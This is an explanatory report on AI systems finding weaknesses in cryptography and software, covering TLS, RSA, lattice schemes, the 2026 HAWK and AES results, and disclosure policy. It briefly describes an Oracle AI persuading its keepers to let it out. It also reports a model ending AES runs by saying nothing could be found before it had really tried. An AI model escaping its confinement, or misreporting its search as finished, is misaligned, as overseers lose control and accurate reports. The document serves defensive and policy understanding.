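# Cryptographic breaks and software vulnerabilities discovered by AI: disclosure, migration and secrecy

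## Oracle answers, encryption and software flaws: the background

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep messages private, detect changes to them and check who sent them. Nearly all web traffic depends on it, and the programs that implement it contain mistakes, as all large programs do. AI systems can now find weaknesses in both the mathematics and the programs. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies would not publish the methods. Anyone who makes such a discovery has to decide whom to tell and when, because defenders need the knowledge and attackers could use it.

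*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether a superintelligent system would be safe if it could act in the world only by answering questions. It calls such a system an Oracle AI and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Much of that danger comes from the oracle's own goals, since a clever enough system might persuade its keepers to let it out. But even an oracle that has no goals and answers honestly can be dangerous. If it correctly describes the fastest way to factor large numbers, or lists every flaw in a popular operating system, whoever reads the answer can use it to do harm. The AI systems of 2026 are not oracles in the strict sense, because many of them write and run programs. The oracle is a limiting case, which shows that confining a system does not prevent people from misusing the answers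 it gives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An oracle that wrongly reported a break could also do damage by setting off an expensive panic, but that falls outside the definition. Several of Bostrom's subtypes fit cryptography closely. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the working code of an attack. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared specialist may need only the general approach, and sometimes showing that something is possible makes others more likely to repeat it, as in Bostrom's example of the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public,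 which saves an adversary from having to search for it. Clumsy concealment can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

*Guideline for Using Crypto Standards*, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for US federal agencies, divides any use of cryptography into an algorithm and a key. The algorithm is a mathematical procedure that anyone may know. The key is a value fed into that procedure, and security depends on keeping it secret because an attacker normally knows the algorithm already.

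In symmetric cryptography, both parties use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble messages. It is fast and suits large amounts of data. The difficulty is getting the key to both parties. NIST mentions using a trusted courier, but that doesn't work when a new customer opens a bank's website.

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret even if someone reads all their messages. The oldest method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, can be shown with small numbers. The two strangers publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. One secretly picks 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The other secretly picks 3 and by the same steps sends 10. The first then raises 10 to the 7th power, the second raises 17 to the 3rd, and both take the remainder on division by 23. Both get 14. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, but not the secret powers or the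 14. Trying every power takes seconds with numbers this small, but nobody has published a way to recover the secret power in a useful time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which most websites use, follows the same plan with points on a curve in place of remainders. The belief that no fast method exists is called a hardness assumption.

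Key exchange gives two parties a shared secret but does not show either of them who the other is. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer has a pair of related keys, one private and one public. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signer usually signs a short fingerprint of the message, computed by a hash function. NIST asks that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If somebody could find a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first would also be valid for the second.

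Anyone using a public key still needs to know whose it is. A certificate ties a name to a public key, and a trusted organisation called a certification authority signs it. Browsers come with a list of the authorities they accept.

### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens a bank's page, the browser and the bank's server run a protocol called Transport Layer Security, or TLS. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies the current version for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. TLS is designed to keep the channel private even when an attacker completely controls the network between the browser and the server.

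The browser sends the first message, which contains a random number, a list of the symmetric ciphers and hash functions it supports, and its half of a key exchange (the 17 in the toy example). The server picks from the list and returns its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret, and a hash-based procedure turns that secret into a set of symmetric keys. Everything sent after this point is encrypted.

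Next the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks the authority's signature and the bank's name. Because a certificate is public and an impostor could have copied it, the server also signs the whole exchange so far with the private key that matches the certificate. An impostor without that key cannot produce the signature, and a signature copied from an earlier visit will not match the new random numbers. Each side then sends a check value, computed with the new keys over all the messages, which exposes any tampering. The customer types a password only after these steps, and symmetric encryption protects the password, the balance and the payment orders in transit.

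Public-key methods are therefore used in the first moments of the visit, and the security of the rest depends on them. An attacker who could solve the key exchange could read the session without breaking the symmetric cipher, and one who could forge signatures could pose as the bank.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

The bank's server can expose its secrets even when the mathematics behind its encryption is sound, because the software it runs can have flaws. For example, a programmer might forget to check a message's stated length against its actual length. A visitor could then send four characters, state the length as sixty thousand, and get back sixty thousand characters from the server's memory, perhaps including the private key. The Heartbleed flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, which became public in 2014, worked in much this way.

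The flaw is the missing check. An exploit is the message that uses the flaw to steal data, or the program that sends that message. A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone writes an exploit, and many flaws never yield one. A patch is the corrected code. It protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it lets anyone find the mistake by comparing the old code with the new. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet been able to fix.

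A flaw in one library's elliptic-curve code differs from a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography itself. The library's maintainers can correct the code, but if the underlying mathematical problem turns out to be easy to solve, there is no coding error to fix.

### Why such answers are destabilizing

An exploit may be a few lines long, and a new algorithm may fit in a short paper. Either can be copied at no cost, and no one can recall the copies. With most other dangerous technology, an attacker who has the design must still find materials and build something.

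The same answer also works in many places, because the internet runs on shared methods. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* draws on measurements by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. In the third quarter of 2026, 95.10% of web requests on its network used the encrypted form of the web protocol, and 93.89% of web traffic used either TLS 1.3 or QUIC, a newer transport protocol that uses the same handshake. This standardisation is mostly a benefit because experts can examine a few methods closely, but it also means those methods can fail everywhere at once.

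Repair is slow. The best-measured case is the move to post-quantum key agreement, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review*, the company switched it on by default across its network in October 2022, but a connection could use it only if the visitor's browser also supported it. Some three years later, Cloudflare put the share of human web traffic with this protection at 52%. A wider count that includes bots stood at 57.30% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.04% a year before. This was close to the easiest case, because one company ran the servers and a handful of browser makers sent out automatic updates. But nobody was treating it as an emergency, so a more urgent change might go faster. American and British authorities aim to complete the wider migration by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic,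 OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Later upgrades can't protect sessions that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

### Four kinds of answer

How bad an answer is, and who can do anything about it, depends a good deal on what sort of answer it is.

The most far-reaching discovery is a general algorithm against a hardness assumption, such as a fast way to recover the secret power in Diffie–Hellman. No vendor can patch this. Standards bodies have to offer a replacement that rests on a different problem, software makers have to build it in, and every operator has to switch. Whether this is urgent depends on how many steps the algorithm takes at the key sizes in use. The best published general method for breaking an n-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^128 for a 256-bit key. A new method that took n^20 steps would be vastly faster for very large keys, and would astonish mathematicians.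 But at 256 bits it would take 256^20 steps, which is 2^160, so it would be slower than the existing method. Cryptographers would call this an asymptotic break. A practical break defeats the key sizes people use, with resources some attacker could obtain. An asymptotic break may later be improved into a practical one.

An attack on one standard or key size is narrower. It might break short keys but not long ones, or exploit a peculiarity of a single design. The standards body can withdraw the weak option, and operators can switch to another that their software already supports. TLS allows this because the browser and server choose from lists of algorithms at the start of each connection. Rescorla's revision also forbids versions 1.0 and 1.1. The remedy works less well where a method is built into a chip, and it fails if every option on the list rests on the same broken assumption.

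Responsibility for fixing a single software flaw is usually clear. The vendor or volunteer maintainers write a patch, and the owners of the machines install it. Most users of a browser that updates itself may have the patch within days or weeks. But there may be nobody to write a patch for an abandoned program or a device whose maker has gone out of business.

Each flaw in a bulk list has its own maintainer, but nobody owns the list as a whole. Somebody must confirm the entries, remove duplicates, decide which to handle first and find the right people to tell, and those people have limited time. As a hypothetical example, if a list holds 10,000 real flaws and 100 developers can each repair two a week, the work takes 50 weeks. An attacker with the same list can start with whichever flaw is easiest to exploit. A longer list is also harder to keep private, because more people have to be told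 about some part of it.

### Disclosure, staged migration and withholding

Whoever holds one of these answers can respond in broadly three ways. Disclosure means telling everyone at once or, in coordinated disclosure, telling the people who can fix the problem first and the public after an agreed delay. Staged migration means replacing the weak method system by system, normally starting with the most important systems, and it can begin before outsiders know exactly what is wrong. Withholding means keeping the method of attack secret, either to protect people until a fix is in place or to use it for intelligence. These responses can be combined. Anthropic and OpenAI informed the US government, brought forward the migration of their own systems and kept the methods of attack secret.

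Bostrom argues that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because information has large benefits and ignorance has dangers of its own. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information, and the remedy is to supply more. He also warns that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that even a country concerned only with military strength does better with openness, at least in peacetime. Bostrom nonetheless holds that some future discoveries could do tremendous harm if misused. Secrecy may also fail when the secret is a mathematical fact or a flaw in a program that anyone can examine, because other people or AI systems may find it independently. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and the original holder may never learn that it has happened.

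## Why public-key cryptography rests on unproven assumptions

RSA, a method for encryption and digital signatures that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, can be illustrated with small numbers. The key's owner picks two primes, say 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The owner then subtracts one from each prime, multiplies the results to get 60 × 52 = 3120, and chooses a public exponent that shares no factor with 3120, say 17. The public key is the pair 3233 and 17. The private key is 2753, because multiplying it by 17 and dividing by 3120 leaves a remainder of 1 (17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1). Anyone who knows 3120 can find the private key almost at once.

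To send the message 65, a stranger raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the 2753rd power, divides by 3233 and gets the original message, 65, as the remainder.

An eavesdropper who wants the private key needs 3120, and to get it must factor 3233 into its primes, which is easy for a number this small. The first square above 3233 is 57² = 3249, and the difference is 16, or 4². So 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. The eavesdropper then repeats the owner's arithmetic and gets the private key, 2753. RSA is secure only if nobody can do the same to a large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* describes its difficulty as something people believe.

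### What the best published attacks cost

A typical RSA key today has an n of 2048 bits, or 617 digits. Looking for a nearby square is hopeless at that size, but the best published factoring method, the number field sieve, extends the same idea. It looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides (x − y)(x + y), and x − y often shares a prime factor with n, which is easy to extract. To find such a pair, the sieve collects a huge set of numbers that factor entirely into small primes, then multiplies some of them together so that every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the product a square.

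The number of steps is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9, with a correction that fades as n grows. For decades this formula itself relied on unproven assumptions about how often numbers split into small primes. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, described a set of AI-generated papers from Google Research as removing those assumptions, without making the sieve any faster.

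Without the correction, the formula gives about 2^87 steps for a 1024-bit key and 2^117 for a 2048-bit key, so doubling the length makes the job about a billion times harder. The growth is noticeable even on a home computer. Stamm-Wilbrandt's *RSA_numbers* lists about an hour and a half to factor a 100-digit number and nearly 14 hours for a 110-digit one.

The public factoring record is 896 bits. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit challenge number on 3 September 2026, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit number RSA-896 with the help of the company's Claude model and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 years of processor time on graphics chips.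 Weis and Claude had adapted an existing factoring program. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* wrongly calls these records brute force, which would take about 2^440 divisions to try every possible prime divisor of an 896-bit number.

The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the sieve's formula to estimate that a 2048-bit key is 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than the record, RSA-896. At Weis's rate, factoring it would take about a trillion years on one graphics chip, or a million years on a million of them. By the same formula, a 1024-bit key is only about 30 times harder than the record, so it should be considered breakable by a rich attacker.

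Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter because the best published attack on them is slower, taking about the square root of the number of points on the curve. The toy Diffie–Hellman exchange shows how a search can take only the square root of the number of possibilities. An eavesdropper has to find which of 22 powers of 5 leaves remainder 17 on division by 23. Instead of trying them all, the eavesdropper lists the remainders for powers 0 to 4, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4. The fifth power leaves 20. Dividing 17 by 20, in the arithmetic of remainders, gives 2, which is in the list as the second power, so the answer is 5 + 2 = 7. Each division by 20 goes back five powers, so a list of five and a few divisions cover all 22 possibilities, and five is about the square root of 22. On a 256-bit curve, the square root is about 2^128 steps. John Pollard found a version of the method in 1978 that does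 not need to store the list.

RSA needs longer keys than elliptic-curve cryptography because the number field sieve can factor an RSA modulus by collecting and combining numbers that are products of small primes. A variant of the sieve also works against Diffie–Hellman modulo a prime. Points on a well-chosen elliptic curve have no useful counterpart of small primes, so this approach doesn't work against them. NIST estimates that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as strong as a 3072-bit RSA key.

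In 1997 Victor Shoup gave a partial proof that the problem is hard. He showed that any method that only combines elements of the group, ignoring how a computer writes them down, needs about as many steps as the square root of the group's size. The proof doesn't cover attacks that also use the coordinates. In the 1990s mathematicians used extra information of this sort to find fast attacks on certain special families of curves, which standards now exclude.

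### Why no proof of security exists

Complexity theorists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of such problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. Factors are easy to check. Scientific American pointed out that anyone can confirm Lu's record by dividing the challenge number by the 130-digit factor Lu supplied.

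If P equalled NP, every problem with easily checked answers would also be easy to solve, including the problem of getting a private key from a public one. A proof that this is hard for RSA or any other public-key method would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Nearly all specialists believe P ≠ NP, but after more than fifty years nobody has proved it.

The closest result so far came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the question that concerns calculations built only from additions and multiplications. Researchers have regarded it as a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent, a function of an n × n table of numbers, takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations,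 which eventually outgrows every polynomial. The Ω hides a constant. If that constant were 1, the proof would guarantee only about three million operations for a table with 1,024 rows, which a laptop does in well under a second. So a proof that a problem is hard in general may not show that it is hard at the sizes people use.

Encryption based on hard problems requires P ≠ NP, but even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that it is secure (Aaronson 2026, *Every call*). P ≠ NP would mean that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, whereas a cryptographer needs every fast algorithm to fail on almost every key that users generate at random. Many problems that sound hard are easy in typical cases. Even factoring is often easy if the numbers are picked carelessly, since half of all whole numbers are even and therefore have 2 as a factor.

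Factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP. The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Factoring is probably not among them. If the question is whether a number has a prime factor below a million, the full list of its prime factors is a short proof of either answer. Problems with this property belong to the class NP ∩ coNP, which *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) describes as home to "tricky edge-case problems". If any NP-complete problem belonged to this class, NP and coNP would be the same, which few theorists believe. Someone could therefore find a fast factoring method without changing the rest of complexity theory.

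Anyone who can compute an RSA private key from the public key can also factor n, so the two tasks are about equally hard. But nobody has shown that reading a single encrypted message requires the private key. In cryptography, a "proof of security" is usually a proof that breaking a scheme would also solve some named problem, which is still only assumed to be hard.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the theorist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, each consistent with everything proved so far.

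| World | What is true there | What cryptography it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close enough | None that relies on a hard problem |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | None of practical use |
| Pessiland | People can easily produce hard problems, but not along with their solutions | None of practical use |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Symmetric encryption and digital signatures |
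| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret while others listen | Public-key encryption and key exchange as well |

Impagliazzo explained the differences with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem he can't solve. In Pessiland the teacher can set such a problem but can't solve it either. This does little to embarrass Gauss, and it is useless for cryptography because the owner of a key has to be able to do what an attacker can't. In Minicrypt the teacher knows the answer and Gauss still can't find it. In Cryptomania the teacher and a favourite pupil can discuss the problem aloud in front of Gauss and both end up with the answer, while Gauss still can't work it out.

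The internet is built on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania, the world in which secure public-key cryptography is possible. A fast factoring method would not disprove this assumption, since public-key methods based on other problems might still be secure. But each public-key method that is broken removes some of the evidence for it.

### Decades of failed attacks as evidence

Without a proof that a problem is hard, the usual argument for trusting it is that clever people have tried to solve it for a long time and failed. In several cases, people relied on that argument and were wrong.

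In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a system based on the knapsack problem: given a list of numbers and a total, find which of the numbers add up to it. The general problem is NP-complete, so the system seemed to have stronger theoretical support than RSA. The owner starts with a list in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 15, because it is easy to find which numbers from such a list make up a total. The owner then disguises the list, for instance by multiplying each number by 10 and keeping the remainder on division by 31, and publishes the result, 20, 30, 8, 26. The sender adds up the numbers that correspond to the 1s in the message, and only the owner knows how to undo the disguise. But disguised easy lists are a special case of the knapsack problem, and they can be easier to solve than the general problem. Shamir broke the basic system in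 1982. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke a version with forty layers of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic took much longer to break. The problem is like Diffie–Hellman's, except that polynomials with very small coefficients, often just 0 and 1, take the place of ordinary numbers. Don Coppersmith published a sieve-like attack in 1984, and until 2013 nobody found one whose running time grew much more slowly. Then Antoine Joux and others made a string of advances, and in June of that year Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé described an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) steps, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. Designers had expected some schemes built on these fields to take 2^128 steps to break. Early in 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel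 completely broke one of them in about 52,000 core-hours, or a little over two days on a thousand cores.

Both schemes broken in 2022 were candidates in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the last round. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, with a hidden layered structure that lets the signer solve them. Ward Beullens exploited the layers to recover a private key at the lowest proposed security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, which grew out of a 2011 proposal, relied on a secret path between elliptic curves. Each party also had to publish where the path sent certain points, so that the other could complete the exchange. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had moved SIKE forward for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this extra information and a theorem from 1997 to recover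 a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

Factoring has a much better record, though methods for it have improved. In 1977 Rivest estimated that a 129-digit challenge number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. Volunteers factored it in 1994 with better algorithms and about eight months of computing. Since the early 1990s, however, nobody has published a general method whose running time grows more slowly than the number field sieve's. Progress has also been slower than some experts predicted. After factoring a 768-bit number in 2009, one team thought it reasonable to expect 1024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. The public record has still not reached 1024 bits. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents had made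 attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper in November 2026, but that 2048-bit keys remained secure.

The McEliece encryption system of 1978 may have the best security record of any public-key system. It adds deliberate errors to a message, and only the key's owner knows the structure of the code that corrects them. In 2008 Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters showed how to break the original key size in about a week with 200 computers. Larger keys restored the security margin, and decades of research have barely changed how fast the computation needed for an attack grows with key size. However, the public key takes up at least a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 32 bytes for a common elliptic-curve key. Versions that use other codes to shrink the key have often proved insecure.

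Structure is a better guide than age alone to which schemes survive. Small-characteristic logarithms went 29 years after Coppersmith without a major advance, and the sieve's rate of growth has stood for only a little longer. In all four failures, attackers exploited a feature that made the scheme efficient or made it work at all: the disguised list, the small coefficients, the layers, the published points. McEliece's original design exposes less structure of this kind, and so far nobody has found any to exploit in well-chosen elliptic curves. Factoring is harder to classify, because whole numbers have plenty of structure and the sieve already uses some of it.

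A failed search also counts for more if the people searching had the right knowledge. SIKE withstood eleven years of study before researchers broke it with a theorem from a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew well. AI models are trained on a far wider range of subjects than any one specialist has studied, and they can try many approaches at once, so decades of failed human attempts are weaker evidence about what they will find. For example, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model found a weakness in HAWK, a signature candidate that had survived two years of expert review.

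### Why a mathematical advance need not break anything

Suppose someone found a quasi-polynomial factoring algorithm that took exactly b^(log₂ b) steps for a key of b bits. This would be a major advance, but it would not make 2048-bit RSA keys easier to break. Factoring one would take 2048^11, or 2^121, steps, slightly more than the 2^117 given by the number field sieve's formula. At 4096 bits the new method would already be faster, with 2^144 steps against about 2^156, so moving to longer keys would add less security than before. If a later paper halved the exponent, a 2048-bit key could be broken in about 2^60 steps, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker.

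A similar case arose with small-characteristic fields. After the 2013 algorithm appeared, the first careful analysis, by Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and colleagues, concluded that one scheme designed for 128 bits of security still had about 95, and that another had lost no security. Within months, Granger and colleagues had broken the first scheme outright and cut the estimated security of the second to 59 bits. Asymptotic breaks don't always improve this quickly, but the case shows that an early finding of "no practical impact" can soon be outdated.

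Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stresses that, against the current standards, Anthropic's 2026 quantum attack on structured lattices would need more computation than existing attacks. She adds that even a proof of P = NP would matter to cryptography only if the resulting algorithms were efficient. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, agrees that there is no imminent danger but notes that the constants behind such results can be improved, and very often are. Both are right about the present, but Aaronson's point matters more for data that has to stay secret for twenty years.

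### The chance of a fast classical factoring method

A quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm could factor large numbers quickly. No one knows whether an ordinary computer can. One reason to think it might is that some close relatives of factoring have turned out to be easy. Computers can factor polynomials in polynomial time, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that they can also tell in polynomial time whether a number is prime. The argument against is that people have long tried and failed to find a fast method, and this evidence is stronger for factoring than for almost any other problem cryptographers use.

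The programmer George Hotz made the boldest prediction in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (March 2026), which was that AI was only a few models away from a fast factoring program of about 500 lines. Part of the reasoning was a hunch that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate quantum computers, which most specialists doubt. As Hotz says, the prediction doesn't depend on that hunch, but without it the prediction is based on little except confidence in AI's rate of progress.

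In late November 2026, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted that some of the AI companies' unreleased algorithms would break cryptosystems now in use. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks people misread this as news that RSA had been broken. Two days later Aaronson claimed specific knowledge only of a theoretical result that posed no imminent danger, but added that it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unscathed. That judgement covers cryptography as a whole and leaves open whether systems based on factoring will be among those broken.

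Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the theoretical foundations of cryptography, takes a calmer view. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that the mathematical foundations are crumbling and expects AI to help establish what it takes to break a system. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. It relies on public evidence, and some evidence is private. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their December findings to the US government, the National Security Agency called for national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster, starting immediately. That advice makes most sense if the findings concern RSA or elliptic curves. But the authorities also judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, which suggests that the findings don't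 include a way to factor 2048-bit keys with little computation.

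## What AI systems have found in cryptography

Machine learning was first used in codebreaking for narrow statistical tasks. In 2019 Aron Gohr, of Germany's federal information-security office, trained a neural network on Speck, a small cipher designed by the US National Security Agency. Like most symmetric ciphers, Speck repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times, and researchers usually start by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Gohr's network learned to recognise pairs of encrypted messages whose originals differed in a known way. This cut the work of breaking a version with 11 of Speck's 22 rounds from about 2^46 encryptions to 2^38. Other researchers later worked out what the network was detecting and matched most of its performance with conventional statistics.

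Starting in 2022, Emily Wenger, Kristin Lauter and colleagues ran a project called SALSA, which trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to attack lattice problems. The first version recovered secrets of 128 digits, all zeros except for at most four ones. Only about 11 million such secrets exist, so trying them all would also have worked. Later versions handled several hundred digits, but the secrets still had to be mostly zeros, unlike those in the post-quantum standards.

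In both projects, people designed the attack and a neural network carried out one step. By mid-2026, general-purpose language models were devising attacks.

### HAWK and shortened AES

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that NIST advanced in May 2026 to the third round of its search for additional signature methods, according to The Hacker News (2026). A HAWK user creates a key by taking an ordinary square grid in hundreds of dimensions, publishing a confusing description of it and keeping secret how to turn that description back into the square grid. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an attacker could recover keys faster by finding an unusual symmetry, a way of moving the grid onto itself beyond the obvious ones. They left open whether an attacker could find one in HAWK.

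Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a cryptographic weakness. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The human supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model worked on the central idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

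The expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant for researchers to attack, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use are still infeasible to break, but they would need keys twice as long to give the promised security, and short keys were part of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it, Birch reports. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

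Mythos also improved the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a version of the most widely used symmetric cipher. Earlier attacks of this type build an enormous table to look up fingerprints, and at one stage they must try all 256 values of an unknown byte. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for every value of that byte, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the whole attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before. It is still impractical because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages.

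Claude nearly missed the AES attack. Early runs ended with it reporting that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher sent a few short messages asking for new ideas, and Claude found the main one about three days after the last message. So when a model reports that a cipher has withstood its attacks, it may just have stopped trying. Checking the AES attack was harder than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key.

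In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers the two results very different in quality. Their consequences certainly differ, since one ended a candidate scheme's prospects and the other slightly reduced the computation needed for an attack that remains infeasible.

Much of what AI finds is more mundane. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes using agents to propose large numbers of attacks on published schemes, and exact tests to discard the attacks that didn't work. The process broke eight schemes. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, that could be opened to show any message. Another was a voting protocol that let a coercer check how someone had voted. In all eight cases, the designers had made a mistake in building on a hard mathematical problem, and the attack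 did not make the problem itself easier to solve. Anthropic's next results concerned the hard problems themselves.

### What a module lattice is

Lattice cryptography mostly relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Then 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves 13, and 9 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 37, which leaves 3. Anyone who sees the multipliers and these results can find the secret with school algebra, so the owner adds a small error to each result and publishes, say, 14 and 2. An attacker can still find two unknowns by trying every possibility, but with hundreds of unknowns that takes far too long, and school algebra magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

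The exact results for all possible secrets form a regular grid of points, called a lattice, in a space of many dimensions. To recover the secret, the attacker has to find the grid point closest to the published point.

In an unstructured lattice the multipliers are all random, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need a table of 262,144 numbers. A structured lattice needs far fewer because each row of a block determines the next. To get the next row, you shift every number one place to the right and move the last number to the front with its sign changed. If the first row is 2, 7, 1, 8, the next is −8, 2, 7, 1, then −1, −8, 2, 7, then −7, −1, −8, 2. Mathematicians describe this pattern as multiplication in a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The width of the block, here 4, is the ring degree n.

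A module lattice combines several blocks, and its rank k is the number of blocks along each side. ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, always uses n = 256. Its smallest version has k = 2, which gives 512 unknowns but needs only four blocks of 256 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers, and this makes the scheme fast. ML-DSA, the matching signature standard, also uses n = 256, with more blocks.

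The drawback is a regular pattern that an attacker might be able to use. Earlier work suggested that quantum computers could use it. In 2016 and 2017, Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and others described fast quantum algorithms for finding moderately short vectors in lattices of rank 1. Those algorithms did not threaten the schemes in use, which have higher rank and where an attack would require much shorter vectors.

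### The quantum attack on module lattices

The main paper of the four that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026 describes a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If k stays fixed, this is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. The best earlier attacks take a time that is exponential in n × k, the total number of unknowns.

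Suppose for illustration that k is fixed and the attack takes exactly n^(log₂ n) steps. That is 2^64 steps at n = 256, 2^81 at n = 512, and 2^100 at n = 1024. An exponential attack that also took 2^64 steps at n = 256 would take 2^128 at n = 512 and 2^256 at n = 1024. So a designer who lengthened keys by raising n would get much less extra security than expected.

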